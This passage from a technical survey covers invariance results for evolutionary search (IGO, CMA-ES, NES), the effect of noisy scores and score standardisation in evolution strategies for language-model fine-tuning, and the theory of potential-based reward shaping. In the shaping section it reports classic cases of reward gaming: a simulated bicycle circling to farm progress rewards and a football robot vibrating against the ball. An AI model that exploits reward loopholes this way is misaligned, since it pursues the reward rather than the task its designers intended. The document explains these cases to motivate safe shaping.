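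Akimoto and Ollivier also cover the centre and rank-μ updates of CMA-ES with two different learning rates below 1, by treating a generation as an update of C followed by an update of m. For finite batches, they prove only that the probability of improvement approaches 1 as the batch size λ grows, as long as the ideal step would change the distribution. The λ required can depend on the current distribution and on f.

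They prove a parallel result for proportional selection. If f is non-negative and W(x) is f(x) divided by its current average, expected fitness never falls. This again holds for exponential families parameterised by the expectations of their sufficient statistics, with step sizes up to 1. The guarantee covers only the function used for selection, so a search on exp(f) ensures that the average of exp(f) never falls, but the average of f still can.

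### Steady improvement without success

A rising threshold does not guarantee that the search gets near an optimum. With δt = 1, the last Gaussian example becomes the cross-entropy method. In each generation, the mean advances by 0.80 standard deviations and the standard deviation falls to 60% of its previous value. The mean therefore moves by 0.80, then 0.48, then 0.29, and so on, for a total of about 2.01. The median improves in every generation, but the search stalls at about 2.01, even though the function keeps increasing beyond that point.

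Ollivier and colleagues calculated when the variance shrinks for linear fitness functions and infinite batches. For IGO-ML with q = ½, it shrinks at every finite step size. With q = ¼, it shrinks only if δt is above about 0.53. For the CMA-ES updates, it does not shrink at any step size as long as q is below ½. Two IGO methods with the same flow can therefore behave quite differently when they take long steps.

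### Natural evolution strategies and fitness shaping

Wierstra and colleagues introduced natural evolution strategies (NES) in 2008, with nearly the same update but a different derivation. According to *Theoretical Foundation for CMA-ES from Information Geometry Perspective* (2012), the rank-μ update of CMA-ES comes from a maximum-likelihood estimate, whereas NES comes from maximising expected fitness along its natural gradient. In practice, NES programs replace each score f(xₖ) with a fixed number that depends on its rank, a step known as *fitness shaping*.

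Ollivier and colleagues showed that fitness shaping, which at first seemed a useful trick to make the search more stable, changes the goal of the search. The sampled step converges to the IGO step for large batches, so a NES program with ranks follows the gradient of J rather than that of expected fitness. In the example with the rare score of 1,000, the two goals favour different distributions when w rewards the better half. Fitness shaping gives NES the same invariance as IGO, but a rank-based search may not find the highest average score.

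Beyer (2014), in *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, found a further reason to avoid expected fitness. He analysed both versions in continuous time on functions with a single quadratic peak, and proved that the original version converges very slowly. One variable is enough to see why. If f(x) = −x², expected fitness is −m² − v, and following its natural gradient gives

dm/dt = −2vm and dv/dt = −2v².

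The solution is

v(t) = v(0)/(1 + 2v(0)t) and m(t) = m(0)/(1 + 2v(0)t).

Starting from v = 1, the distance to the optimum falls to a tenth of its initial value after 4.5 units of time, to a hundredth after 49.5 and to a thousandth after 499.5. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before, because the speed of the mean is proportional to the variance, which is shrinking.

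The ordinary gradient gives dm/dt = −2m and dv/dt = −1. The mean now converges exponentially, but the variance reaches zero at t = v(0) and then becomes negative, which is impossible. Beyer therefore questioned the claim that the natural gradient is the steepest direction when the goal is expected fitness. It is the steepest for a given divergence between distributions, but not necessarily the fastest way to the optimum.

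Basing the weights on ranks restores the speed of convergence. If the mean is already at the optimum and w is 1 for the better half and 0 for the rest, the variance follows dv/dt = −0.43v and shrinks exponentially. The better half always covers the same range in standard deviations, so the search doesn't slow down as the variance shrinks. Beyer also derived exponential convergence for rank-based weights in many dimensions, in the cases where the search converges, by treating the fitness values as normally distributed. Under the same assumption, he showed that C approaches the inverse of the Hessian up to a constant factor.

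### From continuous time to finite steps

Beyer's criticism concerns expected fitness, and his own results describe a continuous-time flow. Kimura and Akimoto (2026), in *Beyond IGO-Flow*, point out that most convergence theory for IGO is also limited to the flow. They studied finite steps on quadratic peaks, using Gaussians with a full covariance matrix, parameterised by the mean and second moments, and equal weights for the best fraction q of the samples. Their analysis still assumes an infinitely large batch.

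They proved that the covariance matrix shrinks to zero for every q between 0 and 1 and every step size up to 1. Each step raises the expected fitness by at least

δt · (1 − q) · s/√18,

where s is the current standard deviation of the scores. Expected fitness can't exceed the peak, so the sum of all these gains is finite and s must approach zero. On a quadratic peak, that is possible only if the search distribution shrinks to a point. Because of the invariance, the result also covers strictly increasing transformations of quadratic peaks.

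Without further assumptions, this point need not be the optimum. To prove that it is, Kimura and Akimoto assume that q is below ½ and that the step is shorter than the critical length for linear functions. If the mean stopped short of the peak, the shrinking distribution would cover a region where the fitness is almost linear. At such step lengths the variance along the slope would grow, which contradicts the first result. This argument can fail if the distribution is so thin along the slope that growth there hardly matters, so they also assume that the covariance matrix isn't too elongated relative to the peak's contours in a large enough share of generations.

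Experiments with ten variables, curvatures from 1 to 10,000 and q = 0.3 tested when this assumption is realistic. When the initial distribution was wide compared with its distance from the peak, its shape quickly matched the contours. When it was narrow and far from the peak, a large step size could severely elongate it before its mean reached the peak, but a small enough step size limited the elongation.

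Akimoto and Ollivier note that the method with a small batch and very small steps behaves like the infinite-batch method with a different selection function w, so their improvement theorem for equal weights no longer applies.

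## What happens when fitness is measured with noise

The guarantees so far assume that a candidate gets the same score every time it is evaluated. But scores can vary between evaluations, for example because a robot simulation starts from a random position or a language model samples its words at random. Transforming each noisy score can then favour different candidates than transforming the average of several scores.

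### Transforming before or after averaging

Suppose candidate A always scores 1, while candidate B scores 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher mean, 1.2, but wins only 40% of single comparisons. If the search averages 25 scores per candidate, B wins whenever it scores 3 at least nine times, which happens about 73% of the time. With 100 scores per candidate, B wins about 91% of the time.

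Taking the square root of each average doesn't change how the candidates rank. But if we take the square roots before averaging, B's mean falls to 0.4 · √3, or about 0.69, while A's stays at 1, so A becomes the better candidate.

| Quantity compared | A | B in the long run | Chance that B wins with 25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Square root of the average | 1 | 1.10 | 73% |
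| Average of the square roots | 1 | 0.69 | 3% |
| Median score | 1 | 0 | 15% |

When fitness is measured with noise, a method that ranks single scores is invariant if a strictly increasing g transforms each noisy score and both runs receive the same noise. A method that ranks averages is invariant if g transforms the average, but usually not if g transforms each score first. Neither property ensures that the candidate with the best mean stays the best. A method that ranks single scores ranks A higher in 60% of comparisons, with or without the square roots.

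Only positive affine transformations of the individual scores preserve which candidate has the best mean under every kind of noise. If a strictly increasing g is not affine, there are three scores a < c < b for which the point (c, g(c)) lies off the straight line through (a, g(a)) and (b, g(b)). If one candidate always scores c and another scores b with probability p and a otherwise, some p makes their means equal. Their means differ after g is applied to each score. A tiny change in p can then give the candidate with the lower transformed mean the higher original mean, so the transformation changes which candidate is better.

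Such disagreements can't arise if each score is the candidate's true fitness plus noise from the same distribution. The better candidate is then more likely to reach any high score, so it also has the higher mean after any strictly increasing transformation. They also can't arise if rewards are always 0 or 1, because any strictly increasing function is affine on two values.

Invariance also fails if the noise enters after the transformation. Suppose two candidates have true fitness values of 1 and 2, and a sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each measurement. A single comparison is correct 76% of the time. Dividing both true values by ten without changing the noise lowers this to 53%.

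### Averages, medians and larger populations

Averaging can fail when extreme scores are common. Morinaga and Akimoto (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search*, studied stable distributions, a family with a parameter α between 0 and 2. Smaller values of α make extreme noise more common. Averaging K scores multiplies the width of the noise by

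K^(1/α − 1).

Averaging 25 scores cuts the width of Gaussian noise (stability index α = 2) to a fifth. It doesn't change the width of Cauchy noise (α = 1), and it makes Lévy noise (α = ½) 25 times as wide. Morinaga and Akimoto therefore propose sign averaging. They prove that it recovers the order of the medians as the number of samples grows, under assumptions that don't require a finite mean.

For an odd number of scores, applying g to each score and then taking the median gives the same value as applying g to the median. Either way, g doesn't change how candidates rank by median. But the median favours A over B, which is wrong if the goal is the highest mean. *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization* (2019) uses two examples to show that medians can work better than means when the median of the noisy fitness rises with the true fitness.

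Enlarging the population doesn't recover the true ranking. Morinaga and Akimoto measure agreement between the noisy and true rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they match and −1 if one reverses the other. If a random pair of candidates is ranked correctly with probability p, τ approaches 2p − 1 as the population grows. With p = 0.9, it approaches 0.8.

### Noise as part of the search space

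Information-geometric optimisation (IGO) shows what a very large population optimises instead. Ollivier and colleagues write a noisy score as f̃(x, ω), where ω is a hidden random number between 0 and 1 and f̃ is a function without noise. For candidate B, f̃ is 3 if ω is below 0.4 and 0 otherwise. They prove that IGO on noisy scores is the same algorithm as IGO on the pairs (x, ω) with a search distribution that always keeps ω uniform.

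Evaluating a new candidate once is equivalent to drawing such a pair, so both versions receive the same scores and assign the same weights. The distribution of ω doesn't depend on the parameters θ, so it adds nothing to the gradient of the log-probability, and the updates are also the same.

All the general properties of IGO therefore carry over to noisy scores, including the theorem that the threshold score never falls along the flow.

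In the objective J, each candidate's weight becomes

W̄(x) = the average of W(x, ω) over the noise ω.

IGO thus converts each noisy score into a weight according to its quantile and then averages the weights. It never averages the scores.

Suppose the search distribution produces A and B equally often. The scores 3, 1 and 0 then have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If w is 1 for the best half and 0 for the rest, a score of 3 gets a weight of 1 and a score of 0 gets a weight of 0. A score of 1 gets a weight of 0.6, because scores of 1 occupy the quantiles from 0.2 to 0.7 and 60% of that range is in the best half. The average weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the search moves towards A. If w is instead 1 for only the best 20%, the average weights are 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the search moves towards B.

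Whatever the current mix of A and B, B takes over if the rewarded share is below 40%, which is B's chance of scoring 3, and A takes over if it is above 40% but below 100%. This follows from the threshold theorem. In a population of only B, 40% of evaluations score 3, so the threshold for the top 30% is 3, but the median is 0. In a population of only A, both are 1. The result would be the same if B's high score were 300 or 1.01, although B's mean would then be 120 or about 0.40. Very selective weights can therefore favour candidates that are occasionally lucky over reliable ones.

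Ollivier and colleagues also describe an alternative that averages a candidate's quantiles over its own noise before applying w. This can reverse which candidate gets more weight. When w rewards the best 30% and A and B are equally common, the original version gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.4. In the alternative, B's averaged quantiles run from 0.42 to 0.68, so B gets a weight of 0 and A still gets 0.2. The alternative needs several evaluations of each candidate.

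The two versions agree when w is a straight line. A candidate's average weight then depends only on its probability of beating a random draw from the current distribution, with ties counting half. With equal shares of A and B, this probability is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

The probabilities that one type outscores another may not give a fixed ranking. Suppose X always scores 3, Y scores 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1, and Z scores 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 2. Y beats X 60% of the time, Z beats Y 64% of the time, and X beats Z 60% of the time. Which of the three gets the highest weight depends on how common the others are.

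### Ranks and standardised scores for neural networks

Evolution strategies for neural networks usually start each generation from a single list of parameters θ. They create N copies θ + σεᵢ, where each εᵢ is a list of random Gaussian numbers, score the copies and then change the parameters by

Δθ = (η/N) · (w₁ε₁ + … + w_N ε_N).

Here η is the learning rate, and the weights wᵢ depend on the scores. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) bases the weights on the scores' ranks. *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the 2017 paper specifies only "a rank transformation", but that its released code spaces the weights evenly from −½ for the worst copy to ½ for the best. In a large population, a copy's average weight under this rule is its probability of scoring higher than another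 randomly chosen copy, minus ½.

Standardised scores, by contrast, give a copy with a higher expected score a higher average weight in a large population, because all copies share the same mean and standard deviation. In the earlier example, standardised scores favour B, whereas evenly spaced ranks favour A. Taking the square root of each noisy score doesn't change the ranks but makes standardised scores favour A too.

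Most recent work on fine-tuning language models with evolution strategies uses standardised scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, chose them to keep the reward scale consistent across iterations and tasks. They left out the rank transformation for simplicity and suggested that adding it might improve results. Using only 30 copies per generation and the same settings throughout, they fine-tuned seven models on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. All seven ended with higher accuracy than the reinforcement-learning baselines, even though those were tuned separately for each model. These results are consistent with their reason for standardising but don't show that standardising works better than ranking.

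Qiu and colleagues also had the models always choose the most likely next word. A model then gets the same score each time it answers the same set of questions, so the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) describe the same rule in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also with 30 copies, and distinguish the expected reward from the noisy observed one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) standardises scores for "training stability and scale-invariance". Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. EGGROLL builds its random changes from small matrices, which makes populations of over a million practical. Their basic formula uses raw fitness, but Kaya and Hashemi (2026) report in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that EGGROLL normally standardises the scores.

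*EA4LLM* (2025) supports both standardised scores and ranks, and evaluates fitness on a random subset of the data to save computation. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) explains that both methods control the size of the updates, which makes it easier to choose a learning rate, but that only ranks make the search invariant under every strictly increasing transformation.

In the previous section's four-sample example, adding 100 to the fitness magnified a sampling error. Subtracting the mean fitness prevents this. Gupta shows that an update with raw rewards equals the centred update plus η times the mean reward times the average of the εᵢ. This extra term is mostly sampling noise when the model has far more parameters than the population has copies. If the rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the extra term is typically about ten times as long as the centred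 update. Drawing the random changes in mirrored pairs, +ε and −ε, also removes it.

### Measured effects of standardising

In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) compared standardised with raw scores in very small populations of two mirrored pairs per generation. They calculated the difference in reward within each pair, using accuracy on 16 questions as the reward. They tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and question classification (TREC), with three random seeds and 200 generations for each combination.

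Accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six combinations when the differences were standardised. With raw differences, it improved in five and stayed at about its original level in the sixth, the smallest model on GSM8K.

Cho and Han attribute the collapse to the loss of scale. Standardising any two unequal differences gives +1 and −1, no matter how far apart they are, so standardised updates don't shrink with the differences as raw updates do. Ties between the two members of a pair can't explain the collapse, because for the middle-sized model on GSM8K about 19% of pairs tied, so both pairs in a generation would tie only about 4% of the time.

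Their comparison also changes two other things. If the differences are 2/16 and 1/16, the standardised update is about ten times as long as the raw one. Both versions used the same learning rate, so a lower one might have prevented the collapse. Standardising also turns the smaller difference into −1, because it subtracts the mean, and this moves the model towards the worse member of that pair. Cho and Han don't claim that two pairs are always enough or that standardising explains every failure of small populations.

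Kaya and Hashemi examined EGGROLL's version, which standardises the individual scores before comparing the members of a pair. The mean then cancels within each pair, and dividing by a common standard deviation changes only the length of the update. But the standard deviation is computed from the same random population as the update, so populations with a wide spread of scores count for less in the long-run average. Kaya and Hashemi prove that, under mild conditions, this changes the direction of the average update by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of pairs.

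They measured this effect in two parts of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The cosine of the angle between the average raw and standardised updates was 0.9986 with 32 pairs and 0.9997 with 128. A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, so standardising barely changed the average direction at these population sizes. Neither this measurement nor Cho and Han's experiment included ranks, so neither shows whether ranks or standardised scores work better for fine-tuning language models.

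## Potential-based reward shaping and its proof

The transformations so far act on a candidate's whole score. When the candidates are policies that earn rewards over many steps, people often edit the individual rewards instead. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to each reward can change how the policies rank by total reward. Suppose one policy earns rewards of 2 and 2 and another earns 0 and 3, without discounting. The first policy has the higher total, 4 against 3, but after every reward is squared it has the lower total, 8 against 9.

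Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every return by that number. Adding the same number to every reward also preserves the ranking if all episodes have the same length or never end, but it can change the ranking when episode lengths differ. If one policy earns a single reward of 3 and another earns two rewards of 1, the first has the higher return, 3 against 2. Adding 2 to every reward changes the returns to 5 and 6, so the second policy then ranks higher.

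Potential-based shaping can add a different amount to each move and still keep every policy's rank. The amounts cancel over an episode.

### The theorem and the telescoping sum

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell let the designer choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. They proved that the optimal policies for the new rewards are exactly the optimal policies for the old ones.

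To see why, suppose an episode visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Discounting multiplies the shaping reward of the first move by 1, that of the second by γ, and so on, so the shaping adds

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(N−1)(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

to the return. The potential of each state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, both times multiplied by the same power of γ. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and no action can affect that.

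Take γ = 0.9, with potentials of 2 at the start, 5 at a middle state and 0 at the goal.

| Route | Shaping rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Start, goal | −2 | −2 |
| Start, middle, goal | 2.5, −5 | 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 |
| Start, middle, start, goal | 2.5, −3.2, −2 | 2.5 − 2.88 − 1.62 = −2 |

If the reward for reaching the goal is 10, the three routes have returns of 10, 9 and 8.1 without shaping and 8, 7 and 6.1 with it.

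Shaping changes the return of every possible episode from s by −Φ(s), so the expected return from s falls by Φ(s) under any policy, even when transitions and policies are random. The gaps between policies therefore stay the same, as does their ranking, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. If the starting state is random, every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting states. When fitness equals expected return, shaping thus subtracts the same constant from every policy's fitness and preserves their order.

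A second proof works with single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for R, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives the Bellman equation for R + F, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). For γ below 1 and finitely many states and actions, this equation has only one solution, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in s and doesn't change which action is best.

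The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace a similar result to a 1975 paper by Porteus, who called it the transformation method. The theorem holds whether or not Φ is helpful, so shaping can speed up or slow down learning depending on the choice of Φ. For some learning methods, shaping is equivalent to choosing different initial value estimates.

### Bonuses for progress and the circling bicycle

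The 1999 theorem was a response to shaping rewards that had gone wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* discusses a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm had trained the year before to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

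The same flaw appears in a row of four positions with a goal beyond the last one. Suppose every move along the row has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. One step forward and one step back total −2. With a bonus of 3 for each forward step between positions, the same round trip totals 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by moving back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each backward step returns the total to −2. The shaping is then potential-based, with potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0 along the row and 0 at the goal.

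*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a football robot that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. The robot may vibrate against the ball and never try to score. Without discounting, requiring the shaping rewards around every cycle of states to add up to zero prevents all such behaviour. If every state can be reached from every other, this condition also forces the shaping to be potential-based. Any two paths from s to s′ must have the same total shaping reward, since each forms a cycle with the same path back. We can therefore fix a reference state and define Φ(s) as the total along any path from there to s. Φ is like height on a landscape, where a walk that ends where it began has no net climb. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops this connection formally and shows that potential-based shaping can be interpreted as a gradient.

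With discounting, a cycle can have a positive shaping total. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that cycles earn nothing, and explains that the total over the whole episode matters instead. Suppose γ = 0.9, the current state has a potential of −10, and the goal has a potential of 0. A two-step loop back to the current state earns (0.81 − 1) · (−10) = 1.9 in shaping rewards. Going straight to the goal earns 10. Looping first earns 1.9 and then 0.81 · 10 = 8.1, for the same total of 10.

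Parr notes that programmers sometimes leave out the discount factor and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) even though the agent discounts its rewards, which breaks the cancellation. In the example with potentials of 2, 5 and 0, the direct route still yields −2, but the route through the middle yields 3 − 0.9 · 5 = −1.5. A round trip from the start to the middle and back yields 3 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.3, so the agent can again increase its return by cycling if the task's own rewards are small enough.

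### Why no other form is always safe

The theorem has a converse. If a shaping rule F, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state, is not potential-based, then there are transitions and original rewards for which adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal. The converse does not imply that this happens in every environment.

Part of the proof is simple. If F adds different amounts for two actions that both lead from s to s′, let the original reward be higher for the action with the smaller F, by half the difference between the two F values. Adding F then reverses which action is preferred.

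So suppose that F depends only on the two states. Let E be a terminal state, with no rewards after it. A potential-based rule with Φ(E) = 0 pays −Φ(s) for a move from s to E, so the only candidate for the potential is Φ(s) = −F(s, E). If F does not have the required form, there are two states s and m for which

Δ = F(s, m) + γF(m, E) − F(s, E)

is not zero. This is the difference in shaping between a detour through m and the direct route to E. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build a three-state environment around this difference. In s, one action leads straight to E and pays Δ/2, while another leads to E through m and pays nothing. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2. Adding F gives the detour an advantage of Δ, so it now wins by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is better at first and the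 direct route wins after shaping.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and moving from the start to the middle gives a bonus of 0.5, with no shaping elsewhere, so Δ = 0.5. If the direct route gives a reward of 0.25 and the detour gives none, the bonus makes the detour better, with a return of 0.5 against 0.25. But if reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 by either route, the bonus only raises the detour's return from 9 to 9.5, still below the direct route's 10. A rule that isn't potential-based can therefore be used safely if the gaps between the policies' returns are known to be large enough. If the gaps are unknown, only the potential-based form guarantees that the optimal policy won't change.

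Ng, Harada and Russell claim their converse only for cases where no further assumptions are made about the environment. Their proof needs considerable freedom to choose the transitions. *Reward Shaping* notes that Jenner and colleagues established a similar converse under weaker assumptions.

The converse also covers only rules that depend on a single move. Bahrpeyma describes generalised reward matching, which gives a bonus when the agent earns it and subtracts it later in the same episode, increased to offset discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 that is removed three steps later requires a deduction of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. The rule has to keep track of past bonuses and subtract them all before the episode ends. A newer method, ADOPS, uses the learner's value estimates to adjust any bonus that would make an inferior action look best. It doesn't need episodes to end, but its guarantee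 assumes that the learner follows only stable policies once it has converged.

### What must happen at the end of an episode

The telescoping sum leaves the term γ^N Φ(s_N) at the end of an episode, and the theorem holds only if this term vanishes or is at least the same for all policies.

If the task never ends and γ is below 1, it's enough for Φ to be bounded, since γ^N then shrinks the term to zero. Every potential is bounded when there are finitely many states, but with infinitely many, a potential can grow as fast as discounting shrinks it. Suppose the states are the positions 0, 1, 2, … on an endless road, with γ = 0.9 and Φ(n) = (10/9)^n. Moving forward earns a shaping reward of zero at every step, while staying at position 0 earns −0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of −1, so shaping gives moving forward an advantage of 1 over staying. Without discounting, the 1999 theorem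 assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

When episodes end, the potential of the terminal state can change which goal the agent prefers. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the first goal has a value of 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with zero reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. At γ = 0.9, the values are 900 and 109.

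Even with a single goal, shaping can change which route is best, because γ^N depends on when the agent arrives. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal gives a reward of 10 and has a potential of −20. Before subtracting Φ(s₀), the shaped return is 10 − 18 = −8 if the agent reaches the goal in one step and 9 − 16.2 = −7.2 if it takes two, so the slower route becomes the better one.

Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the final move to zero, but he shows that this only shifts the problem to the state before the goal. With the potentials 2, 5 and 0 from the first example, the direct route gets no shaping reward, while the route through the middle still gets 2.5. If the reward at the goal is 10, the route through the middle has a discounted return of 11.5, compared with 10 for the direct route.

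His solution is to set the *potential* of the last state to zero. The final shaping reward is then −Φ(s_(N−1)), which cancels whatever the agent had gained by moving to states of higher potential or lost by moving to states of lower potential. The original paper had specified the shaping rewards for actions taken in goal states, but agents never act in those states. It had not specified the potential of goal states, which determines the shaping reward for reaching them.

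The same rule applies to time limits. If a robot simulation stops after 1,000 steps, the state at that moment counts as terminal for that episode and needs a potential of zero, even if it occurs in the middle of another episode. Otherwise, the shaped return contains an extra reward that depends on where the robot was when time ran out.

The terminal condition also explains why adding a constant b to every reward can change the optimal policy in a task that ends. In a task that never ends, adding b is potential-based shaping with Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task with terminal states, this potential isn't allowed, because Φ must be zero at those states.

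### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise Φ as they or the learning program find out more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is possible if the shaping reward for the move at step k is

γΦ_(k+1)(s′) − Φ_k(s),

where Φ_k is the potential in force at step k. The sum telescopes as before, since the program values each state the same on arrival as on the next departure. In Bahrpeyma's formulation, the ranking of policies from a fixed starting state stays the same if the task never ends and the potentials stay within a common bound, or if every episode ends and the terminal potential does not depend on the agent's last action. The usual choice for the terminal potential is zero.

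Suppose the potential of the middle state rises from 5 to 8 as the agent arrives. If the program uses 8 for both the arrival and the departure, the detour earns 5.2 − 0.9 · 8 = −2, the same as the direct route. If it uses 5 for the arrival and 8 for the departure, the detour earns 2.5 − 0.9 · 8 = −4.7.

Such mismatches can easily occur in programs that store past moves and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating a stored move. If the program recalculates only the arrival potential, the terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both potentials with the newest Φ, the shaping is valid for that version of Φ, but the learner faces a new problem each time Φ changes. All these problems have the same optimal policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will find one while Φ keeps changing.

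The guarantee also depends on what makes Φ change. If Φ changes on a fixed schedule, one can include time in the state and apply the theorem. If Φ depends on the learner's value estimates or stored experience, the state would have to include those too. Bahrpeyma cautions that a result about this much larger process does not imply that the optimal policies of the original environment stay the same.

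### Several agents

A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process to several players, each with its own actions and rewards. Its solutions are Nash equilibria, sets of policies in which no player can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. Lu and colleagues prove that adding γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) to each player i's reward leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if terminal potentials are zero. The players can have different potentials.

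The result follows from the single-agent theorem. As long as the other players keep their policies, they are in effect part of player i's environment, so shaping lowers player i's expected return from s by the same amount, Φᵢ(s), under every policy it could follow. A policy change that didn't benefit the player before shaping therefore still doesn't. Devlin and Kudenko published a proof of this half in 2011. Lu and colleagues add the converse, that for any other shaping rule there may be a game whose equilibria change, and prove it with the three-state environment above.

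Nonzero potentials at terminal states can also change a game's equilibria. Grześ considers a game in which two players share their rewards. The first player can choose a safe branch that pays 9. On the other branch, the players get 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Suppose the game then ends, there is no discounting, and the potential is 30 at the mismatched outcome and 0 at all other states. Shaping raises the payoff of a mismatch from −10 to 20, so a mismatch becomes an equilibrium, although in the original game the first player would do better by taking the safe branch.

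The theorem shows that shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but it doesn't determine which of them the players will reach. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) covers shaping for rewards with a separate component for each objective.

### Which transformations preserve which results

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers several results that people compute from rewards, including optimal policies, and determines which changes to the reward leave each one the same. The paper keeps the environment fixed, assumes γ is below 1 and sets all terminal potentials to zero. Each result in the table stays the same under the changes listed in its row and their combinations, and under no others.

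| Result | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Value of each action, Q(s, a) | Redistribution over next states |
| Boltzmann policy at a fixed temperature | Redistribution over next states; potential-based shaping |
| Return of every possible episode | Shaping with zero potential in all starting states; any change to unreachable moves |
| Preferences between lotteries over episodes, by expected return | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; positive scaling; any change to unreachable moves |
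| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the reward is 10 for one and 0 for the other. Changing both rewards to 5 leaves Q the same, but it changes the returns of individual episodes, so it may affect a search that ranks candidates by single noisy scores.

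A Boltzmann policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T). Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in s. This shared constant cancels, as in Boltzmann selection, but a change of scale does not. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that maximise a combination of return and entropy.

The condition on starting states matters for comparisons between episodes that start in different states. Suppose one episode starts in a state with a potential of 5 and has a return of 10, while another starts in a state with a potential of 2 and has a return of 9. Shaping changes the returns to 5 and 7, which reverses their order. The ranking of policies by expected return stays the same, because all policies have the same distribution of starting states.

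Skalse and colleagues also study which reward changes preserve the order of all possible pieces of episodes by return. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant always does. Apart from changes to the rewards for impossible moves, any other change that preserves the order must apply a strictly increasing function to the individual rewards and map zero to zero. In some environments every such function preserves the order, while in others only scaling does. For example, squaring non-negative rewards meets these conditions, but it reverses the order of the reward sequences 2, 2 and 0, 3 when γ is close enough to 1, so it fails in any environment where an agent can earn both.

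The last row of the table allows the most freedom. The designer chooses any function Ψ of the state that is zero in terminal states, gives every optimal action in s an expected reward of Ψ(s) minus γ times the average of Ψ(s′), and gives every other action any smaller amount. In a task with one decision and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the new rewards could be 3, 1 and 2, or 3, −100 and 2.9. Such a change can reorder all the suboptimal policies. It requires the designer to know the optimal actions in advance, whereas potential-based shaping requires no knowledge of the environment.

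## The effect of reward shaping on an evolving population and on a learning agent

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but people normally add it to speed up the search. Its effect on speed depends on how the method uses rewards. It usually doesn't help an evolutionary method that scores each policy by its return, but it can greatly speed up or slow down an agent that learns from every step.

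### A constant that every policy shares

Suppose fitness is the discounted return of an episode that starts in a fixed state s₀ and ends in a terminal state with zero potential. Shaping then adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's fitness.

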